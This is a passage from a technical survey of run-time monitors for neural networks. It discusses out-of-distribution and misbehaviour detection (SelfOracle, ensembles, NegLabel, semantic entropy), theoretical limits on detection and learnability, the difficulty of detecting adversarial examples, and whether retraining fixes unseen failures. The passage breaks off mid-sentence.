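Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle, which Xiao and colleagues later compared with SelfChecker, on this idea. SelfOracle watches the images from a simulated car's front camera and tries to predict a crash or a departure from the road several seconds in advance. For an image with $n$ pixel values and its reconstruction $x'$, the error is

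$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Stocco and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on normal driving and choosing the value that only a fraction $\epsilon$ of normal errors should exceed. For one autoencoder, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038 and thresholds of about 0.056 for $\epsilon = 5\%$ and 0.065 for $\epsilon = 1\%$. The method needs no examples of crashes. SelfOracle also averages the error over the last few frames so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm.

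They tested it on three driving networks, three tracks and eight sets of conditions, for 72 simulations in all. One set of conditions matched the training data, and the other seven added rain, snow, fog, a cycle of day and night, or a combination. They cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds, and an alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The totals for the best autoencoder, and for their own version of an older method called DeepRoad, were:

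| Detector | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, $\epsilon = 5\%$ | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| SelfOracle, $\epsilon = 1\%$ | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| DeepRoad, $\epsilon = 5\%$ | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving alongside the 77%, but its table gives 4.6% for that threshold, or roughly one false alarm a minute. In bad weather, more than two-thirds of the alarms were false. Safe windows outnumbered dangerous ones by about sixteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct ones, despite a high AUROC of 0.924.

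A threshold set from normal data alone can also be too high. A version of SelfOracle that predicted each frame from the previous ones had nearly the same AUROC, 0.915, and raised no false alarms in normal conditions, but its threshold was so high that it predicted only 10% of the misbehaviours.

The detector did almost as well six seconds before the crash as it did closer to it. Stocco and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because their simulator made the weather worse gradually and the images were already unusual long before the car got into trouble.

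*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports the main criticism of SelfOracle, that it uses no information about the network that drives the car. The two share only their training images. SelfOracle may therefore raise an alarm in unusual weather that the driving network can handle, or miss a mistake that the network makes on an ordinary sunny road. But this independence also lets engineers add the detector to any driving system without access to its internals.

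Averaging the error over all pixels can also hide a small unfamiliar object. If the usual error is 0.038 and the object fills 1% of the picture with an error of 0.5, the average rises only to 0.043, well below either threshold. A child in the road might fill less than 1% of the picture. The SelfOracle tests could not reveal this problem because they used weather, which changes the whole picture.

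A powerful model may also accurately reconstruct images unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of textures and used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to restore them. Although the model had been trained on ImageNet, it often restored the textures accurately, so it failed badly at detecting them. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

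More recent systems predict what the camera will see next. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites. They trained one model to predict the next frame in videos of successful readings, and another to do the same for videos of known failures, such as a pipe hiding the needle. If only the first model predicts well, the system classifies the reading as a success. If only the second does, it classifies the reading as a known failure, and if both predict badly, as an anomaly. The robot can then respond differently to known failures and anomalies, which a single anomaly score would not allow.

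Ho and colleagues set each threshold with conformal prediction, which takes a high quantile of the scores on separate calibration videos. This limits the rate of false alarms if new normal videos come from the same source as the calibration videos, which they say they cannot assume for a robot in the field. They report an accuracy of over 90%, but on only 135 test videos from two sites, with anomalies such as glare, shadow and blur.

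### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Training on normal pictures pushes the networks to agree on normal inputs but not on objects missing from those pictures, such as an airplane, so disagreement may indicate an unfamiliar input.

Entropy makes this measurable. The entropy of a set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. If $\bar p$ is the average of the networks' probabilities, then

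$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as pictures so blurred that people label them differently, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, the remainder $I$, comes from having too little data to know which network is right. Two networks that tell cats from dogs might give these results:

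| Input | Probability of "dog" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Airplane | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Another airplane | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Total uncertainty is the same for the blurred pet and the first airplane, and only the epistemic part distinguishes them. An ensemble cannot detect the case in the last row because both networks make the same mistake.

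Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, even if measured perfectly, is the wrong quantity for OOD detection. With unlimited normal data, they say, there would be no doubt about which weights are right, so epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero everywhere, including on inputs the classifier has no label for, such as airplanes. A detector based on epistemic uncertainty would therefore get worse as the training set grew.

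They tested this on a ResNet-18 with three classes (airplane, dog and truck). They kept its features fixed and estimated a distribution of plausible weights for the last layer. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single network.

Defenders of ensembles can reply that even unlimited normal data remove epistemic uncertainty only for normal inputs. Suppose that two features are always equal in normal pictures, and that the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Normal data can establish that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, but not the individual weights. A network with weights (2, 0) and one with weights (0, 2) therefore agree on every normal picture. On an unfamiliar picture with features (3, −3), the first gives a difference of 6 and the second −6, so the first assigns 99.8% probability to "dog" and the second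 99.8% to "cat".

This reply seems right, and it weakens the evidence from the experiment, which varied only the last layer of one network and did not train an ensemble. A layer on top of fixed features has relatively few weights that the data could leave undetermined. But the reply shows only that networks can disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and separately trained networks with the same design often learn the same shortcuts. An ensemble of five also takes five times the computation of a single network, in both training and use.

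### Vision-language models

The cat-and-dog classifier fails on airplanes partly because it can only divide its probability between "cat" and "dog". A vision-language model can supply the missing alternatives. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained on a huge number of captioned pictures to turn images and phrases into vectors, so that the vectors for a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. Engineers can use it as a classifier without further training by listing the class names and choosing the one whose vector is most similar to the image's.

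The simplest detector of this kind, maximum concept matching or MCM, applies a softmax to the similarities and flags a low maximum. NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a long list of unrelated labels, taken from the dictionary database WordNet and chosen to be unlike the class names. If $s(x,c)$ is the similarity between picture and phrase, $C$ is the set of class names and $U$ the set of unrelated labels, the anomaly score is the share of the softmax that goes to the unrelated ones:

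$$N(x) = \frac{\sum_{u \in U} e^{s(x,u)/\tau}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{s(x,c)/\tau} + \sum_{u \in U} e^{s(x,u)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", the unrelated labels are "runway" and "teapot", and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. An image of an airplane has similarities of 0.20 to "cat", 0.22 to "dog", 0.26 to "runway" and 0.15 to "teapot", so its score is 0.98. An image of a dog, with similarities of 0.22, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.17 in the same order, scores less than 0.001. The airplane can score high even though "airplane" is not on the list, because an unrelated label matches it better than "cat" or "dog" does.

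*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared NegLabel with MCM. With ImageNet as the normal data, NegLabel's FPR@95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's. NegLabel did worse than MCM on some other datasets, where the WordNet labels were a poor guide.

De la Jara and colleagues also explain why MCM misses some anomalies. They distinguish level, which is how well a picture matches its best class, from sharpness, which is how much that class stands out from the others. MCM measures only sharpness, because softmax discards the level of the similarities, as it does with logits. When the normal pictures showed 200 species of bird, MCM accepted 23% of the anomalies, while the maximum similarity, which keeps the level, accepted 2%.

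Their remedy ranks each new picture against normal ones on level, sharpness and an existing detector's score, then uses the worst of the three ranks, so a picture has to look normal in all three respects to pass. This lowered MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and required only unlabelled normal pictures.

### Semantic entropy in language models

Language models produce sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so the ensemble's measure of disagreement has to change. A model can word the same answer in many ways, and counting each wording as a different answer would make the model look uncertain when it is not.

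Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning. The program puts the same question to one model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model then compares the answers in pairs, and puts two answers into the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, $q_m$ is the share of answers in group $m$, and the score is

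$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_m q_m \log_2 q_m$$

Suppose ten answers to a question about when a bridge opened are all worded differently, so the entropy over wordings is 3.3 bits. If all ten give 1932, the semantic entropy is 0. If six give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1930, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits, and the program can warn the user or decline to answer.

The method catches made-up answers that change each time the model is asked. It misses an error that the model repeats consistently, for instance because its training text contained the same false date many times, just as an ensemble misses an airplane that every member classifies as a dog. It can also raise a false alarm on a question with many correct answers, such as a request to name a French river, because those answers differ in meaning. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating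 one, and comparing them adds more.

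## The case that out-of-distribution is the wrong thing to detect

Nearly every detector described so far measures either how unusual an input is under some model or how uncertain the network's prediction is. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity shows whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, which is what OOD detection is meant to determine. Guérin and colleagues would instead detect whether the network's prediction is wrong, regardless of the input's source.

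### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Training rewards a classifier for learning what separates its classes from one another, but not for learning what separates them from everything else. This is the core argument of a position paper that Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new pictures from these classes correctly. But its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Fur is probably enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have fur too. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

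Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, since a network with only three classes is easy to criticize. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's features to tell normal images from OOD images. Real detectors don't have access to the anomalies in advance, so they treat the oracle's AUROC on fresh images as the best any feature-based detector could achieve. The oracle still made mistakes on the harder OOD sets, and Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible.

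The oracle's error is only a rough estimate of how much the normal and OOD features overlap, and some detectors could do better. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary. If the normal features formed a ball and the OOD features surrounded it, the oracle would fail, while a detector that simply measured distance from the centre would succeed. The oracle also uses only the last layer of features, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost.

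Li and colleagues' other finding about features is more useful. They combined the normal and OOD features, found the directions in which these varied most, and kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256. Computing the Mahalanobis distance in only these directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

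Using fewer directions can work better because irrelevant ones add noise to the score. Suppose that a network's features are independent and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on normal images. The Mahalanobis score is then the sum of the squared features. With 10 features, normal scores average 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and an anomaly that shifts one feature by 4 averages 26. With 1,000 features, normal scores average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The same anomaly averages 1,016, and the AUROC is only about 0.60 because the increase of 16 is small compared with the variation from the 999 irrelevant features.

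Engineers cannot simply discard those features, because they do not know which ones a future anomaly will shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set, detection got worse on textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to find the relevant directions from normal data alone, but on the transformers they did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse.

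### Uncertainty about the label

Another problem with scores computed from the logits is that they measure how unsure the network is about which known label to give, and it can be unsure about a normal image. A photograph of a desk might show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, which are all ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several correct labels, then tried to distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD images using these scores. The AUROC was only around 0.6.

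The network can also assign high confidence to an image that belongs to none of its classes. The ImageNet networks were as confident on pictures of striped textures as on normal images, and every logit-based score performed close to chance at telling the two apart.

With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs (its FPR@95) across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD sets. The averages for the maximum logit, entropy and energy were also above 60%.

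Li and colleagues found much the same with text. They took BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data, Multi-NLI, cover many genres. On sentence pairs drawn from image captions, a dataset called SNLI, the four scores had an FPR@95 of 95% or 96%, which is no better than guessing. (On QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, their text reports more than 92%, but their table gives 83% to 88%.)

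The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Its captions are therefore a covariate shift, and BART may well label them correctly. If it does, an engineer would probably want the detector to accept them.

### What broader training changes

Pretraining on many kinds of object gives a network features for things that its final list of labels leaves out. Li and colleagues accept that this generally improves detection, but say that it does not solve the problem. They compared twelve models of increasing size. Even with the largest, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six real detectors did worse than the oracle at every size.

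An error of just over 5% means an AUROC of nearly 0.95, well above what the OpenOOD detectors achieved on near-OOD images with a thousand known classes. This model's features evidently contain most of the information needed to detect the anomalies. The claim that training doesn't push a classifier to learn what distinguishes an anomaly therefore applies mainly to narrowly trained networks. For the largest models, the harder problem is finding the relevant directions in the features without having seen the anomalies.

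Li and colleagues tested the softmax score on 54 models and found that it generally improved with the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Among the most accurate models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD without being much more accurate. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so, as with Tiny ImageNet, some of the benefit may come from having seen the anomalies during pretraining.

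### Rejecting wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues would judge a monitor by a different standard. If $f(x)$ is the network's label and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the ideal monitor is

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means an alarm. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. The training data do not appear in the definition, so nobody has to decide how bright a picture must be before it counts as out of distribution. Since every network has its own scope, a retrained network would need a new monitor.

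The two groups of critics disagree about some inputs. Suppose the network is unsure about the photograph of the desk and labels it wrongly. Li and colleagues would count an alarm as a mistake because the photograph is in-distribution, but Guérin and colleagues would want one.

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the choice of standard matters, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as three sets of known classes. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three with adversarial examples. With two network designs, this gave 54 tests.

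The first experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every normal one. Even on new classes, where OOD detection should be most useful, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the tests, because the network also mislabels some normal inputs. It missed a larger share when the OOD inputs were altered pictures or adversarial examples. It also rejected many altered pictures that the network had labelled correctly.

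The 7% depends on how many anomalies the test contains. Anomalies are likely to be much rarer in deployment, which makes the perfect OOD detector look far worse. The table below assumes 10,000 normal inputs and a network with 93.7% accuracy, like the one in the brightness experiment. The network makes 630 errors on the normal inputs and mislabels every input from a new class.

| Inputs from new classes | Errors in total | Share that a perfect OOD detector catches |
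|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,630 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,630 | 61% |
| 100 | 730 | 14% |

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including the softmax score, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting OOD inputs or on detecting the network's errors. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but nobody could have predicted this from its OOD detection results. The benefit of clipping activations with ReAct was also clearer when they scored error detection.

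These results support Guérin and colleagues' advice on how to test a monitor, but building one that meets their standard is harder. If the cat-and-dog classifier received only cats and dogs, engineers could reverse every answer that a perfect monitor rejected, which would give them a perfect classifier. Nobody should expect a score computed from the classifier's own features to make that possible.

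Their standard is also ambiguous. They argue against the usual definition of OOD by asking whether a badly overexposed picture of a dog should still count as a dog. But if the correct label is unclear, we can't determine whether the network got it wrong.

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that classifiers tend to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a density model to a classifier's features and found that the classifier's errors tended to occur where the density model assigned a low probability. This held for ordinary mistakes on test data as well as for adversarial and OOD inputs. Unfamiliarity is therefore a reasonable signal for a monitor to use, even if engineers should judge the monitor by the errors it catches.

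Caution can also justify rejecting inputs the network would label correctly, such as medical images from a scanner nobody has tested it on.

### Anomalies that no score can detect

Li and colleagues argue that OOD detection is not inherently difficult and that current methods address a different problem. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. For any score, there is some source of anomalies on which it does no better than chance, even if its designer knew the distribution of normal inputs exactly.

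The proof constructs anomalies whose distribution differs from that of normal inputs but whose scores are distributed the same way. For example, suppose normal use produces only the inputs A, B, C and D, equally often, and a detector gives A and B a score of 1 and C and D a score of 2. A faulty source produces only A and C, equally often. Half of its inputs score 1 and half score 2, just as in normal use, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

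The engineer could switch to a score that gives A and C a 2 and the others a 1. At a threshold of 1.5, this detects the faulty source every time, with a false-alarm rate of 50%. But it is useless against a source that produces only A and B. The proof only works if different inputs share a score, which is hard to avoid when a detector reduces thousands of pixel values to one number.

The theorem is less worrying than it sounds. The faulty source in the example produces only inputs that also occur in normal use, like a camera frozen on an ordinary frame. A check on single images cannot detect the fault, but the classifier can still label the frozen image correctly.

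Zhang and colleagues point out that detection can be perfect when the anomalies never occur in normal use, because a perfect density model would give them a density of zero. They think the usual benchmarks meet this condition, since nobody would ever expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

If so, Glow's high likelihoods for house numbers are model errors. In the earlier example with Gaussian pixels, a perfect model failed only because the anomalous images could also have been normal ones. Model error is a more hopeful explanation, since engineers can try to improve a model. But Zhang and colleagues also show that a very small estimation error can ruin detection, so detection remains difficult in practice.

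### When detection is learnable

Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows detectors to use the true distribution of normal inputs, but real detectors have to learn from examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close in performance to the best detector in a given set, whichever of the permitted anomalies then occur.

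Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of a detector $h$ on normal inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of anomalies it accepts. If anomalies make up a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, the overall error is $R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

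where $\inf$ means the lowest value that detectors in the set can reach. In other words, being good at accepting normal inputs must not get in the way of being good at rejecting anomalies.

This condition can fail whenever normal inputs and anomalies overlap. Suppose normal inputs are A or B, equally often, and anomalies are B or C, equally often. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on anomalies, so the right-hand side is 0. But every detector must either accept or reject B, so if half of all inputs are anomalies, its overall error is at least 25%.

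The algorithm also cannot learn whether to accept or reject B, because its training data contain only normal inputs and so look the same however common anomalies are. When anomalies make up 10% of inputs, accepting B gives an error rate of 5% and rejecting it gives 45%. When they make up 90%, the two error rates are swapped.

Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap. The anomalies may lie in any gap between the normal inputs, and a network of fixed size can only draw boundaries of limited complexity. That limit guarantees learning in ordinary classification, but here it makes learning impossible unless the detectors can accept only a limited number of inputs as normal. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

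Digital images technically satisfy this condition, because only finitely many are possible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. A guarantee that depends on this number being finite is of little practical use to an engineer with 50,000 training images.

Restricting the anomalies gives more useful results. If there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can be close to the best both on normal data and on every permitted source of anomalies. Fang and colleagues say that, by this result, detection is learnable when the anomalous images clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

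Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability requires one number of training examples to suffice for every permitted distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes this definition by letting the number depend on the distribution. Several of the negative results then become positive, but engineers cannot work out in advance how many examples they need.

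The natural objection to these impossibility results is that real anomalies are not arbitrary. A car's camera will capture fallen trees and strange vehicles, but never most of the patterns that a mathematician could construct. Zhang and colleagues would agree, since they want researchers to specify which anomalies matter before comparing detectors. But if a detector works only for a specified family of anomalies, somebody has to foresee that family. This weakens the case for run-time checking, whose supporters wanted protection from failures that nobody had foreseen.

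### From detecting attacks to classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed that detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to labelling them correctly than many researchers had hoped.

A detector is robust for a picture $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered copy within $\epsilon$, either labels the copy correctly or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

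An attacker gives this classifier a copy $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector labels $\hat x$, the classifier outputs that label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture $x$ is within range. Any picture $x'$ that it finds satisfies

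$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the detector cannot have given it a wrong label.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver should get 000 or 111. One or two flipped bits produce a different pattern, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. It can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what it received.

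This classifier is impractical because searching every picture within a given distance takes far too long for a real network. But building it requires no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are currently limited more by data than by computing power. A claim of robust detection at $\epsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at $\epsilon/2$.

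Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector, whose published results on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% for changes of up to 10/255 per pixel, while the best classifier available reached 59%. Most developers had tested their detectors only against attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later defeated many of the detectors.

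The theorem leaves detection with an advantage, because a detector can handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. Provably robust defences fit this pattern. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and one detector has a proven accuracy of 37% for changes up to 8/255.

The argument also needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for stickers on an image, the number of adjacent pixels they change, does not. The theorem covers only adversarial examples, so it does not show that OOD detection in general is as hard as classification. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, for example, is not a slightly altered cat or dog and has no correct label to recover.

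### Learners that may abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained a positive result by changing what the learner knows. Besides labelled training examples, it gets a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use, and it may decline to answer. If training inputs come from a source $P$ and later inputs from any source $Q$, they show how to achieve, with high probability,

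$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[\text{reject } x] + \Pr_{x \sim Q}[\text{accept } x \text{ and mislabel it}] \le \epsilon$$

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for numbers inside some unknown interval and "no" for numbers outside it. The training examples from 3 to 7 are labeled "yes", and those at 1 and 9 are labeled "no". One end of the interval must therefore lie between 1 and 3, and the other between 7 and 9. A learner that rejects inputs in those two gaps and answers everywhere else never makes a mistake.

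If all the training examples are labelled "no", the interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner then needs the unlabelled inputs to decide where to answer. It rejects any gap that contains more than $k$ of them and answers "no" in the rest. It makes at most $k$ errors on the batch, because the whole interval has to fit into a single gap.

Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, starts with an ordinary classifier. It looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. The training data cannot determine which classifier is right where the two disagree, so Rejectron rejects those inputs and repeats the search. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$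 rounds.

This does not contradict Fang and colleagues' result, because their learner never sees an input from actual use. Goldwasser and colleagues also guarantee less, since they limit how often the system rejects normal inputs, which come from $P$, but not how often it rejects inputs from $Q$. The rejection rate on $Q$ can exceed the rate on $P$ by as much as the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same input. At a distance of 0.3, a system that rejects 1% of normal inputs may reject up to 31% of the new ones, and at a distance of 1 it may reject all of the new ones.

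The guarantee also requires more training data. With $n$ examples and rules of complexity $d$, the error shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with $d/n$ in ordinary learning, where the source of the data doesn't change. For $d = 100$ and a million examples, that is 1% against 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

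Their main result also assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known family and stays the same after training, so the guarantee does not directly cover new classes. Rejection can still work on new classes, as an experiment with handwritten letters showed. A simple variant of the algorithm, trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case, rejected mostly capitals.

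The need for a batch is the biggest practical obstacle. An attacker who finds one mistake can exploit it repeatedly, and a check on single inputs will accept every copy because each looks harmless on its own, whereas a batch reveals the suspicious cluster. Batch checking works for a website that reviews its image filter every night, but a car has to decide about a pedestrian before the rest of the batch arrives.

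### What the critics would do instead

Guérin and colleagues would keep the existing scores but test them by how many wrong predictions they reject. They would also include OOD inputs in the test data, which researchers who study misclassification rarely do. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopts their standard.

They would also fit the monitor without the training pictures that the network gets wrong, since these can enlarge a box. With those pictures removed, a simple box monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, averaged over the 54 tests, and about 68% of its alarms were correct either way. The gain is small, but removing the pictures takes almost no extra work.

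Li and colleagues recommend that engineers first decide whether they want to detect a change or cope with it. When a hospital replaces its scanner, it usually wants the network to keep working. Designers make networks insensitive to such differences, for instance to where an object appears in the picture, so a network's outputs are a poor way to detect the change. Some methods that lower a network's confidence, such as outlier exposure, can also lower its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes.

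For new classes, Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining. They would add an "anything else" class only where engineers can collect examples representative of future anomalies, and they consider collecting such examples unrealistic for automated driving. In the long run, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. By Bayes' rule, this requires some model of the anomalies, and they do not say where it should come from. Even a detector with a perfect estimate would flag every image from the hospital's new scanner, including those the network labels correctly.

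## Whether retraining fixes failures that were not in the data

Tian and colleagues tested DeepTest's repairs only on the kinds of change used in retraining. To find out whether retraining also fixes failures that were not in the data, researchers have to leave some failures out and test the network on them afterwards.

### Repairing one cluster of errors

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, ran a direct test on two networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They first used a separate network to extract features from the pictures each network mislabelled, then clustered those pictures by their features and their correct and predicted labels. They treated each cluster as one fault, which gave 187 faults for a 12-layer network and 177 for ResNet20. They discarded the few errors that fitted no cluster.

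For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the network on the original training data plus a random 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. They repeated this five times with new random selections.

| Network | Accuracy before | Rest of the same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 0% | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 0% | 69% | 29.80% |

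(The ten results for the 12-layer network average 64.64%, so 66.64% is probably a misprint.)

The repair clearly also worked on pictures that the network had not trained on, as long as they came from the same cluster. The individual figures are rough, because a cluster of forty pictures leaves only six for testing.

A linear classifier shows why a repair might reach some failures and miss others. One training step on a failure with features $\phi_a$ adds a small multiple $c$ of those features to the weights, so the score of another input $b$ changes by

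$$\Delta z_b = c\,\phi_a \cdot \phi_b$$

Take a pedestrian detector with three features: a human outline, glare and a walking frame. It has missed a pedestrian against a low sun, with features (1, 2, 0). If $c$ is 0.1, training on this failure raises the score of another low-sun pedestrian, at (1, 1.5, 0), by 0.4. The score of a pedestrian with a walking frame, at (1, 0, 2), rises by only 0.1. A road sign in the same glare, at (0, 2, 0), also gains 0.4, so the detector may start to report people who aren't there. (In a deep network the features change too, so this is only a rough guide.)

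Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain the smaller gain on other clusters similarly, suggesting that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. But the gain could also appear without any fault being fixed. The networks scored 0% before retraining only because the clusters consist of pictures they got wrong, and almost any other network would get some of those right. The 12-layer network mislabelled 1,707 of the 10,000 test pictures. A second network with the same error rate might share 1,234 of those errors and make 473 new ones. It would then score 27.7% on the pictures the first network mislabelled.

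The detailed results suggest that me-too errors of this kind likely caused most of the gain. The 12-layer network's accuracy on the other clusters was between 27% and 29%, whichever cluster was added to the training data. If failures in different clusters shared causes, training on some clusters should have helped more than training on others, although averaging over so many clusters would hide part of the difference.

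The experiment needed a control network, retrained for equally long on the original data alone and tested on the same clusters, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues do not describe one. If such a network also scored about 28%, the repair would not have carried over to other clusters at all, and the gain within a cluster would be about 40 percentage points instead of nearly 70. The researchers would also have to count the pictures that the network labeled correctly before retraining and now gets wrong, because the clusters contain only old errors and accuracy on them cannot reveal new ones.

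The missing control matters a great deal in the earlier example of a fleet with a thousand equally common causes of failure. Perfectly repairing every cause that appeared in 200 million miles left the fleet failing at 82% of its original rate. If those repairs also removed 28% of the failures from unseen causes, the rate would fall to 59% of the original, or one failure every 1.7 million miles. If the 28% is only a reshuffling of errors, the rate stays at 82%.

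### Training against one kind of attack

Adversarial training makes transfer easier to study, because a computer can produce as many failures of one kind as the researchers want. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used 32 attacks, made up of five types at six or seven strengths each:

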